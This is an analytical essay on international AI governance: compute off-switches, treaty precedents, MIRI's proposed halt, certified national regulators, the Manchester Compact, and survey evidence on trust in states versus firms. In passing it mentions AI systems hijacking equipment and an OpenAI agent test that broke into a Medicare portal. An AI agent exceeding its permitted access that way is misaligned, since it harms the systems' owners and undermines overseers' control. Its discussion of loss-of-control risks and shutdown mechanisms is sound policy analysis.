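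The critique he found most compelling is that superintelligence may arrive before the defenses do. To gain time, he would first make people legally liable for the harm their AI causes, perhaps including the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks. If liability proved too weak, he would put a chip in industrial AI hardware that lets it run only while three international bodies each sign a weekly approval. At least one would have no military ties, and any one of the three could stop the machines by refusing to sign. He wants to be able to cut the world's computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two.

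This scheme also centralizes power, but only narrowly. The three bodies could stop every large data center in it, including those that serve armies, but they could not use the AI themselves or single out a rival's machines to switch off. Buterin calls the scheme a stopgap because he expects that within about five years a laptop will do what only a supercomputer can do today.

### What the number of holders does to the odds

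The main reply to Buterin and to Davidson and Hadshar is that every additional holder adds another chance of an accident or theft. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) compares a superintelligence race among several powers to "global Russian roulette" and warns that the least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone. It cites a 2020 count of 72 AGI research programs in 37 countries, a number that a merger of the American labs would barely reduce.

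Suppose each of five holders has a 1% chance of a serious failure every year, and the failures are independent. The chance that all five avoid failure in a given year is 0.99⁵, or about 95.1%, so the chance of at least one failure is about 4.9%, compared with 1% for a single holder. Over ten years, it is about 39%, compared with less than 10%.

The holders' risks are not independent if they share a weakness. If all five used the same training method or the same cloud company, one flaw could cause them all to fail in the same year. The chance of at least one failure would then be lower than 4.9%, and only 1% if they always failed together, but no unharmed holder would be left to help. Racing makes each holder less careful. If it doubled each holder's risk from 1% to 2%, and failures were independent, the chance of at least one would rise to about 9.6%.

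These figures also assume that nobody can contain another holder's failure. That is true of leaked weights but may not be true of a coup. Suppose each of the five holders has a 1% chance per year of attempting to seize power, and each of the other four has an independent 50% chance of stopping the attempt. Only one attempt in 16 would succeed, so the yearly risk of a successful seizure is about 0.3%, compared with 1% for a sole holder whom nobody can stop. But if the four rivals all depend on one cloud company, so that they either all stop the attempt or all fail, half of all attempts succeed and the risk rises to about 2.5%. With these figures, five holders are safer than one only if the others can stop more than about four attempts in five.

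Commenters disagreed about how often that would happen with AI that has the wrong goals. One thought attackers had the advantage, so a single dangerous system could undo the work of many safe ones. One author replied that a single responsible lab could save the rest, for example by finding and sharing a way to make AI reliably safe, or by proving to everyone that standard methods produce dangerous models. If five labs each had an independent 40% chance of making their AI safe, there would be a 92% chance that at least one succeeded and a 99% chance that at least one failed.

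The author expected the successes to matter more for the next few years, but said this could easily reverse once AI could design world-ending weapons. He later became more worried about racing, but still thought two projects were probably better than either one or six.

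## Whether international AI agreements move control from firms to states

A merger of the American labs would not restrain developers in China and elsewhere, so restraining all of them would take agreements between governments. Opponents of state control can object that any such agreement gives the state control of AI. They can argue that governments, not companies, sign treaties, and that a government can promise only what it can enforce. Since the labs hold most of the powers that make up custody, a government would have to take power from its labs before it could promise anything useful about them.

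The objection is nearly right about who signs international agreements. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) points out that ICANN, a private non-profit organization, regulates the internet's domain names worldwide without a treaty. The labs could set up a similar body, but it could not compel a lab that refused to join.

Governments often make international promises before they acquire the power to enforce them, so the claim about enforcement gets the order of events wrong. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, and Congress passed the law that applied it to American companies in 1998. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government likewise plans to seek common international safeguards before it introduces its own AI law. But a government that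 never acquires enforcement power will break its promise if a lab resists, so it eventually needs some power over the labs, and how much depends on what it promised.

### Forbidding, licensing and operating

A government forbids something when it sets a limit for everyone, such as a maximum size for training runs. It licenses AI when officials approve or refuse each company or model. It operates a system when its own staff or contractors run it.

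A government can use a model only if it operates the model. A state that stops a lab from training a model cannot use that model to read its citizens' messages, because the model does not exist. A ban therefore takes a great deal of power from the lab but gives the state only the power to block training, so most of the power the lab loses is not transferred to anyone.

Licensing gives officials more influence over labs than a general limit on computing power does. An official who must approve every model could delay one until the lab drops a usage rule the government dislikes, such as Anthropic's refusal to allow mass surveillance of Americans. A computing limit gives officials less to bargain with because it applies equally to labs the government likes and those it dislikes. But it also blocks harmless large models that a competent licensing office might have approved.

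### What earlier treaties did to companies

The most ambitious plan was for nuclear energy. In March 1946, advisers to the US State Department explained in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* why they did not trust inspection alone. A reactor that generates power can also make plutonium for bombs, so if any country or company could run one, inspectors would have to work out what its owner intended. If only an international agency could run reactors and mine uranium, anyone else's reactor or mine would be a warning sign, whatever the owner said. The advisers also thought that an agency that only policed others would soon know too little to recognize new dangers, and would not attract good scientists.

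Bernard Baruch presented a version of this idea to the United Nations that June. *The Baruch Plan* (1946) would have created an International Atomic Development Authority to own or manage all dangerous atomic work and license the rest. Otherwise Baruch wanted "as little interference as may be" with private and corporate arrangements. The authority would spread its plants around the world, although Baruch warned that a government that seized a plant might build a bomb within 12 months. He also insisted that no great power be able to veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union expected the United States and its allies to outvote it in the UN, and was working on its own bomb. It demanded that the Americans give up their weapons first, and the plan failed.

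The Baruch Plan would have taken dangerous nuclear work mainly from states rather than firms. The American government already owned the wartime bomb plants, and in the summer the plan was proposed, Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission its near-monopoly without any treaty. If the plan had succeeded, that agency would have been the main loser in the United States.

Later treaties left companies in charge of their plants. Under Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons accept international inspection of all their nuclear material in peaceful use, whoever owns the plant. Their governments must keep accounts of the material, so companies have to keep records and admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Private power companies in Japan run reactors under this system. The IAEA cannot close a plant, though it can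 report a violation to the UN Security Council.

The Chemical Weapons Convention covers much more of ordinary industry. Article VI requires governments to declare plants that handle certain chemicals above set amounts and to let international inspectors visit them. Article VII requires each government to make violations a crime for anyone on its territory. Companies need government approval to make the most dangerous chemicals, which have few uses except as weapons. Most other chemical makers only have to file paperwork and host an occasional inspection.

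In the negotiations that led to the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the Soviet Union wanted only states to operate in space, while the United States wanted to leave room for companies. Under the compromise in Article VI, companies may operate in space, but a government must authorize and continually supervise them, and it bears international responsibility for what they do. This is a form of licensing, and it has not produced a state monopoly. By 2024 SpaceX, a private company, was launching more rockets into orbit than any government. If an equivalent rule had covered AI agents in June 2026, Australia could have held the United States responsible for OpenAI's break-in at the Medicare portal, so the US government would have had a strong reason to supervise OpenAI's tests.

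The Montreal Protocol of 1987 capped and then cut each country's production and consumption of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer (Article 2) and restricted trade with countries that stayed out (Article 4). The US Environmental Protection Agency divided the American quota among existing companies according to their 1986 output and let them trade their shares. Scarcity pushed up prices, and Congress taxed the chemicals from 1990, partly to recover the companies' windfall. The quotas also kept out newcomers, which fits Stigler's view that regulation often benefits the firms it regulates. If governments shared out a limited amount of AI training in the same way, the existing labs might benefit too.

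| Agreement | What governments could do to companies | What companies kept | Limits on governments themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 (never adopted) | Exclude them from dangerous work, which an international authority would run | Safe work, under license | No atomic weapons or dangerous plants of their own |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, Article III | Demand records and admit inspectors | Ownership and operation | No nuclear weapons (Article II), except for five countries |
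| Chemical Weapons Convention, Articles VI and VII | Demand declarations, admit inspectors, prosecute violators, approve the most dangerous production | Ownership and most production | No chemical weapons (Article I) |
| Outer Space Treaty, Article VI | Authorize and supervise | Ownership and operation | No nuclear weapons in orbit (Article IV) |
| Montreal Protocol, Articles 2 and 4 | Cap production, restrict trade | Ownership, and production within the cap | The cap covers the whole country's output |

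The four treaties in force show that governments can restrain a dangerous industry without running it. They are an imperfect guide to AI because the same chips can run an old, permitted model or train a new, forbidden one, which revives the problem that worried the State Department's advisers in 1946. The chips can stay in private hands if inspectors can tell these uses apart, but otherwise the argument for a single owner becomes much stronger.

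### Certifying national regulators

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. Each certified country would have its own regulator, which would license models trained with more than a set amount of computation (for example 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law), the firms that train them, and data centers with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Labs would have to submit their plans before training a model, and the regulator would control access to the finished model.

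Countries would enforce the system through trade restrictions, much as Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol does. They would refuse imports that contain AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell chips to those countries. Certification could itself require a country to write these bans into its laws. The bans would then apply by default, so a government would need political will to exempt a violator rather than to punish it. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, think a few major countries could start the organization and draw in the rest.

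This plan moves control over releases and the power to stop development from labs to national regulators, while the labs keep their models and profits. The transfer is substantial and gives officials discretion over individual companies. The power goes to each country's own government because Trager and colleagues expect countries with frontier labs to fear that international inspectors would leak the labs' secrets. A small country without the staff to inspect its firms could ask the international organization to do it, but would still impose the penalties itself.

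### Halting superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards superintelligence built with today's methods as a threat to everyone's life, has drafted a much stricter treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban all training runs above 10²⁴ operations, while Trager and colleagues would license runs of that size. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from both American and Chinese on-site inspectors. Smaller runs would need no permission, and people could keep using existing models.

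Article V of the draft would give governments 120 days to place every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a facility that inspectors can visit. Large data centers could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. The treaty does not require public ownership of chips, though some governments might find it the easiest way to comply. Scher and colleagues suggest that the American government could comply through compulsory purchase.

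The labs would lose the power to build better models, which is most of what their investors are paying for, but their governments would not gain that power. The US government could block a medium-sized American training run on its own, but it would need China's agreement to approve one. An American official would therefore find it hard to reward a friendly lab, but could still punish an unfriendly one by withholding approval.

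### A joint laboratory

A joint AI laboratory run by several governments could transfer more control from firms to states than any other kind of agreement, but only if it had a monopoly. European governments run CERN together without forbidding anyone else to study particles. A joint AI laboratory on those terms would compete with firms for chips and researchers but take no legal power from them.

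Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) notes that most proposals for an international project generally require all frontier development to happen inside it. Forethought's own plan, modeled on the satellite consortium Intelsat, largely does the same. Governments would then have to close down competing work at private labs, and the joint body would operate the frontier systems or hire a lab to do so. This applies to AI the approach of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 proposal for international control of atomic energy, except that companies now do the work governments did then.

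One paper in the series suggests a narrower monopoly, in which the project would restrict only the most dangerous abilities, especially the ability to do AI research. Labs could keep developing useful abilities such as forecasting. That might make the plan more acceptable to industry, but nobody knows whether developers can separate these abilities. Another paper proposes that the United States pause frontier development for one month once AI crosses agreed thresholds, and use the time to negotiate treaties. Even a one-month pause would require a power to stop development that Congress has not given to any federal body.

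### The Manchester Compact

The agreement closest to actual diplomacy asks for the least, at least so far. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which Britain will seek during its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

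- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, so that governments and the public know about them.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The announcement leaves open who would step in when a model goes wrong. The first guardrail would transfer control to states only if a government stepped in, and that government would need the power to shut down a model. The announcement also leaves open whether independent experts would check models at a lab's invitation or under a legal requirement. Burnham said that "elected governments serving the public" must shape AI's future, which points toward legal powers, but for now he has asked companies to be transparent and offered them testing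 by Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute was due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, and these may settle some of the questions.

Most of the labs the compact is meant to restrain are outside Britain's reach. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, a Chatham House article, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain can lead on guardrails against the loss of control but needs the United States and China to join. If those two governments signed the compact but only repeated their labs' existing promises, it would be an international form of self-regulation.

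### Tools that a state could turn on its citizens

Even a treaty that only bans certain activities needs ways to detect violations, and governments can use these for other purposes. Trager and colleagues would require data centers to report customers who train frontier models or use them for high-risk purposes. A government might use such reports to help identify journalists investigating its hacking operations. MIRI's plan is harsher on researchers because it would restrict some AI research outright and check compliance partly through interviews, informants and intelligence work. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, but those people would be supervised in a way that few scientists outside weapons work have been.

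Scher and colleagues' treaty would restrict research because they think surveillance would otherwise have to spread. They cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third every year. Without the restrictions, inspectors who start with clusters of 16 H100s would have to watch clusters of about five after one year, two after two years, and single chips after three. Eventually they would have to watch home computers. The treaty therefore has to intrude on either a few researchers or, before long, many computer owners.

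The American government has already used treaty powers beyond their purpose. Prosecutors used the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention against Carol Anne Bond, who had spread toxic chemicals on the car, mailbox and doorknob of her husband's lover, causing a minor burn on the woman's thumb. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that the law did not cover such a local crime. The same law lets a company refuse to admit inspectors until the government obtains a warrant. An AI treaty could copy that safeguard, and could limit inspectors to learning in general terms what a chip is doing, without access to users' conversations.

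Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse their system, but argue that the present course is more dangerous to freedom because between one and ten people might end up controlling the first superintelligence. That argument is strong if superintelligence is near and somebody can control it. If it is decades away, people would live with the surveillance all that time for protection they did not yet need.

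### Agreements that limit the state

Treaties also make states give things up, which the objection that they empower states overlooks. The Chemical Weapons Convention required governments to give up far more than companies. By July 2023 its members had destroyed every stockpile they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. Some governments cheat. Syria joined in 2013, and international investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin, a nerve gas, in 2017. The Soviet Union's secret anthrax program showed that a ban on state weapons achieves little without inspectors.

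The AI proposals differ on whether to restrict governments' own AI projects. Article IV of MIRI's draft forbids governments, including their militaries, to exceed the training limit, which would outlaw the secret government project that Aschenbrenner predicted. Trager and colleagues exclude from their proposal any AI built under a state's direct authority for military or intelligence purposes. They would welcome arms control but expect it to be slower and harder to achieve, and they hope civilian rules will provide a trial run.

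If a treaty exempts military projects, a government that finds the civilian rules too strict could move frontier work into one. The exemption would then encourage the state takeover that the treaty's critics fear. Closing the loophole would mean letting foreign inspectors into military data centers, which governments may well refuse.

### What states would take anyway

Even without a treaty, governments are likely to gain much of the power that a certification system would require. Washington restricted Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in the summer of 2026, Beijing began demanding security assessments of public chatbots in 2023, and American states passed their safety laws, all without a treaty requiring it. A treaty would add permanence, since a president could not drop an international commitment as quietly as President Trump dropped President Biden's reporting rules.

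An agreement might even prevent a larger transfer of control to states. The Cairo Review describes a suggestion by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, that the United States use its lead to build an international system modeled on the IAEA, possibly including China. According to the essay, such a system would let the US and Chinese governments discuss release limits and crises before their security officials decide that only unilateral state control is safe, but it would face major political obstacles.

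Suppose, with invented figures, that without a treaty a government has an 80% chance of acquiring licensing power over its labs and a 20% chance of taking them over. A treaty raises the chance of licensing by 20 percentage points, to 100%, but calms the race and so lowers the chance of a takeover by 10 points, to 10%. Someone who thinks a takeover would do more than twice as much additional harm as licensing should support the treaty, even if they mainly want to keep the state out of AI.

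### How much each agreement requires

| Agreement | Power a government needs over its labs | What the labs keep | What the government gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manchester Compact, as announced | Perhaps none; to guarantee all four guardrails, a power to inspect, demand reports and intervene | Ownership and, unless governments intervene, release and development | Nothing specific |
| Certification of regulators | Licensing of large models, firms and data centers | Ownership, operation and profits | Free trade in AI with uncertified countries |
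| MIRI's halt | A ban on large training runs, inspection of chips, limits on research | Existing models and, in most cases, their chips | Its own large training runs, including military ones |
| Joint laboratory without a monopoly | None | Everything | Money, and sole control of the laboratory |
| Joint laboratory with a monopoly | A ban on frontier work outside the project | Existing models, and perhaps contracts to do the project's work | Any separate frontier project of its own |

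Of the plans in the table, only a joint laboratory with a monopoly would necessarily put governments in charge of operating frontier AI. MIRI's halt requires the most intrusive inspection, but it would prevent both governments and companies from building the systems they most want. Certification formally falls between these two plans, but it gives officials the most discretion over which labs to favor. A country worried about such favoritism could ask for published standards and a right of appeal to the courts before it signs, neither of which would make the agreement harder to verify.

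## How trust in states or firms shapes verdicts on international regimes

Two people can agree on which powers a treaty would take from the labs and still disagree about whether to sign it, because one expects governments to use those powers well and the other does not. Trust here is an estimate of how likely labs or governments are to fail. Someone who thinks labs are likely to cause a disaster and governments are not will find most international regimes (the rules and bodies that governments set up together) safer than having none, while someone with the opposite estimates will find them more dangerous.

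### Competence, intentions and checks

A custodian can blunder or abuse its power, and either failure does lasting harm only if nobody stops it in time. Trust in competence is about blunders, and trust in intentions is about abuse. Trust in checks is about whether courts, voters, inspectors or rivals would step in. Roughly,

chance of lasting harm = (chance of a blunder + chance of abuse) × chance that nobody stops it.

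Suppose, with invented figures, that a lab has a 3% chance of a blunder and a 1% chance of abuse, and outsiders would stop half of these failures, leaving a 2% chance of lasting harm. A government has the same chance of a blunder and a 3% chance of abuse, but courts and legislators would stop three-quarters of its failures, leaving a 1.5% chance. A person can therefore think worse of officials' motives than of executives' and still prefer the officials. If AI weakened the checks on government so that they stopped only half of its failures, its chance of lasting harm would rise to 3% and the lab would be the safer choice.

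Different reasons for distrusting government also support different treaties. People who doubt officials' competence should prefer a limit on the size of training runs to a licensing office, since a limit takes less judgment to apply. People who doubt officials' intentions should insist that the limit also apply to armies and intelligence agencies. Those who doubt domestic checks on government may want foreign governments to have a veto.

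That last wish depends on which foreigners hold the veto. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, a survey of 25 countries, found that 44% of Americans trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, 43% trusted the European Union, and only 13% trusted China. A person who trusts only their own government will expect it to obey a treaty while its rivals cheat. Trust in one's own government also varies widely between countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a separate survey in which 81% of Singaporeans but only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. A plan that relies on national regulators will therefore look safer to Singaporeans than to Americans.

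### Four combinations

| Trust in states | Trust in firms | Likely verdict on international regimes |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Favor common tests and standards that labs help to write |
| High | Low | Favor licensing, certified regulators or a joint government project |
| Low | High | Oppose most regimes, but accept voluntary standards among companies |
| Low | Low | Favor either a halt for everyone or wide distribution of AI |

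Many people distrust both states and firms. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found in February that 67% of adults had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or none in American companies to develop and use it responsibly. At least 26% of adults were therefore in both groups.

People who distrust both states and firms disagree about where the danger comes from. Those who mainly fear an AI system escaping control want to halt development, while those who mainly fear the person giving it orders want many developers. A halt works only if governments can find and stop violators, so its supporters must trust states to enforce a ban even if they would never trust them with the technology. Wide distribution instead relies on ordinary people and companies, who must be able to strengthen their defenses faster than attackers improve.

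### People who fit, and people who do not

Peter Thiel, who fears global AI governance, fits the third row of the table. Scher and colleagues fit the fourth, because their proposed halt would bind governments as well as companies. Vitalik Buterin combines both of the fourth row's remedies. He favors distributing defensive technology widely first and keeping an international off switch in reserve.

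Leopold Aschenbrenner wants a coalition of democracies to build superintelligence first and then offer terms to China. He distrusts the labs, which should lead him to favor a regime run by states. His position makes sense only if someone can trust their own government and its allies without trusting a rival.

These matches are weak evidence that trust causes the verdict. Thiel's distrust of a world state is almost the same opinion as his opposition to global AI rules, so one can hardly explain the other. A proper test would measure people's trust before asking them about treaties.

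Chris Lehane of OpenAI's support for an international body is harder to explain by trust, because one might expect an executive at a frontier lab to trust firms and keep governments at a distance. On 13 May 2026, hours before President Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, Lehane said OpenAI would support a global AI body led by the United States, with China as a member. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reports that he compared it to the IAEA. He suggested starting it by connecting the Commerce Department's testing center with the AI safety institutes that other countries are creating. In July, Sam Altman proposed a similar forum that could "serve as a governance mechanism over the labs" and guard against unsafe racing, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

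In September, Lehane (2026) went further in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, calling for mandatory national rules and compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. He also argued that public rules would reduce the concentration of power, because frontier labs now largely set their own rules.

Lehane may trust OpenAI but not its competitors, which a regime would also bind. Commercial interest is another possible explanation, since Altman's forum would make the technology available to countries and companies that follow its rules, and these are potential OpenAI customers. The first step Lehane suggested would also constrain OpenAI little, because linking government testers does not by itself let anyone stop a lab. The Chinese government might still gain something from that step. The Cairo Review argues that if Washington only tries to keep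 AI from China, Beijing will see every safety standard as a possible means of exclusion.

Lehane's other remarks suggest he belongs in the first row. In Axios' *Reimagining government + business + AI* (2026), he said labs and the government depend on each other so much that they might need a new public-private hybrid to manage them. Someone who distrusts both would probably consider such a hybrid the worst of the four outcomes.

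The Trump administration does not fit the table either. Claims Journal reports that White House officials had indicated they would reject worldwide governance of AI, and that the administration was preparing an order that emphasized voluntary domestic testing. It seemed to distrust both foreign states and domestic regulation, so it would be expected to leave the labs alone, but within weeks it was restricting their models by special order. The most likely explanation is that these officials trusted their own judgment but not standing rules, which would bind them and pass to their successors. Their distrust of China also did not stop them from talking to it. Before the summit, they said they would explore a regular channel for discussing AI.

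### Why distrustful people may want more regulation

People who distrust government often want it to do more in ordinary business, although the third and fourth rows assume they want it to do less. *Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2010) compared up to 57 countries, using a survey question about whether most people can be trusted. Countries with more distrust required more steps to open a business legally, and distrust accounted for about a third of the variation in the number of steps. The pattern did not hold among poor countries taken separately.

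The link between distrust and openness to state control also appeared among individuals. In a 2006 survey of formerly communist countries, people who distrusted others were 4 percentage points more likely to think a planned economy might sometimes be preferable to a market. The difference was 3 points for people who distrusted the government and 8 points for those who distrusted foreign companies, according to *Regulation and Distrust*.

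Aghion and colleagues explain this with a model in which dishonest business owners harm other people and dishonest officials take bribes. In a version with invented figures, everyone is dishonest, and each person could open a business that earns between $0 and $100 and does $120 of harm to others. Without regulation, every business opens and earns $50 on average, so society loses $70 per person. If officials must approve each business, they charge a bribe of $50, the price that brings in the most money, and only the half of owners who can earn more than that will pay. Those businesses earn $75 on average and do $120 of harm, a loss of $45 per business, or $22.50 per person in the whole society. The bribe doesn't change the total because it only moves money from owner to official. A total ban would reduce the loss to zero. Corrupt regulation is therefore better than none in this example, and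 people want more of it even when they know it is corrupt.

By the same reasoning, someone who expects labs to do serious harm could support a treaty run by officials they despise. But officials in the model do no harm themselves beyond letting some harmful businesses through, whereas a government that operates frontier AI could use it against its citizens. In the example, regulation would no longer be worthwhile if officials' own abuses cost more than $47.50 per person. The model therefore supports inspection and licensing better than a government laboratory. The surveys also covered domestic regulation, so they do not show that distrustful people would welcome international inspectors.

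### What surveys show

In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) asked Americans whom they would trust to run advanced AI, the question closest to custody. Other polls asked who should make decisions about it. They include Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which the Future of Life Institute published, and Fathom's *AI Governance*. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs* describes a very large online poll that YouGov conducted for Anthropic.

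| Survey | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sargent and colleagues | 2,000 US adults, March–April 2025 | Whom would you trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI? | "None of the above" was the commonest answer; of those who chose a custodian, over half chose a multinational or public-private partnership |
| Bryson Gillette | 2,000 US adults, September–October 2025 | Who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI? | International scientific organizations, national regulators and independent scientific organizations led; AI companies came fourth |
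| Anthropic | 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, November–December 2025 | Do you trust AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used? (paraphrased) | 15% did |
| Fathom | US national survey, spring 2026 | Whom do you trust to govern AI? (paraphrased) | Independent experts 71%, tech companies 61%, federal agencies 51%, elected officials 37% |

Trust in companies ranges from 15% to 61% in these polls, so a single figure is of little use. People may think about companies' motives when a question is about making decisions, and about their knowledge when it lists companies beside experts. Trust also depends on the task. Verasight found that Americans trusted the government about twice as much as Anthropic to judge whether a model is safe. Yet in Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), AI companies scored better than the federal government on using AI responsibly. Many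 Americans may therefore prefer that the government inspect AI rather than operate it.

Distrust of foreign states reduces support for international control. Fathom found that 83% of Americans wanted to slow the development of AGI until people understood its risks better. But when it asked them to choose between international coordination and full American control, only 49% chose coordination, while 41% chose American control, which Republicans preferred. In the survey by Sargent and colleagues, people who worried more about Chinese leadership in AI were more likely to choose the US government or private firms. People who cared more about monitoring AI were more likely to choose a multinational partnership, with each extra point on a ten-point scale raising the odds of choosing it over "none of the above" by about 23%.

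### Does fear come first?

People may also reason in the opposite order, first deciding how dangerous AI is and then trusting whoever would act on that belief. Someone convinced that superintelligence would kill everyone has a strong motive to believe that governments can enforce a ban, because they would otherwise despair.

Some evidence supports this. *AI Topline*, an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 US adults in February and March 2026, found that 83% of people who expected AI's effects to be very negative said the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 43% of those who expected very positive effects. Lehane's position changed in a similar way. In September he endorsed California bills, some of which OpenAI had previously declined to support, and said that a recent jump in capabilities had made the company reconsider. But OpenAI had also just been through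 a summer of embarrassing break-ins and needed goodwill.

Pew's 25-country survey is evidence against the idea that fear of AI produces trust in regulators. In Greece, 62% of people who were mainly excited about AI trusted the European Union to regulate it, compared with 30% of those who were mainly concerned. In 15 countries, excited people also trusted China more than concerned people did. Confidence in regulators may make AI less frightening, or some people may be more trusting in general.

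Trust in government also changes for reasons unrelated to AI. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from Joe Biden to Donald Trump, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 54% to 74%, according to Pew. Among Republicans it fell from 70% to 61%. Yet in early 2026, 77% of Democrats told Annenberg that the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 53% of Republicans. The party with less trust wanted more regulation, as Aghion and colleagues would predict, although some Democrats may only have been criticizing Trump.

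Researchers could separate the explanations by questioning the same people before and after a change of government. If trust comes first, their views on treaties should change with their opinion of the government, even when their estimate of the danger stays the same. A better test would be an experiment in which researchers tell one randomly chosen group about a serious AI accident and another about an inspectorate that abused its powers, then ask both how dangerous AI is and how far they trust an international regime. If news of the accident raised trust in an inspectorate whose record had not changed, that would be good evidence that fear comes first.

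### Terms that people with opposite trust could accept

A limit on training runs that binds armies as well as labs would reassure people who distrust firms, because it would restrain the labs, and people who distrust states, because officials could not build the forbidden model themselves. A joint project that hired private labs would appeal to people who trust companies' skill but not their motives.

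Forethought argues that mutual distrust can make a coalition safer, because each member will demand protection against the others. It adds that few democratic leaders want to become dictators, so the median leader of a group is much less likely to want this than one leader picked at random. If each of nine leaders independently had a 10% chance of such ambitions (an invented figure), the chance that at least five had them would be about 0.09%. But authoritarian movements often spread from country to country, so the risks are not really independent. And in Forethought's plan, the United States could decide ordinary matters alone, whatever the median leader wanted.

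The rule for stopping the project is harder to agree on. If any one of nine governments can stop it, people who fear an accident will be reassured, but people who fear officials will see nine opportunities for blackmail. If six must agree, these reactions will reverse. A treaty could let any member order a two-week pause and require six votes to extend it.

None of this would satisfy Thiel, who fears what such a regime might grow into. A deadline for renegotiation would come closer to addressing that fear. Forethought's draft treaty would replace its interim terms within five years of AGI's arrival or in 2045, whichever came first. Supporters of a lasting halt would have reason to dislike this clause, since it would give governments a fixed date at which they could loosen the limits.
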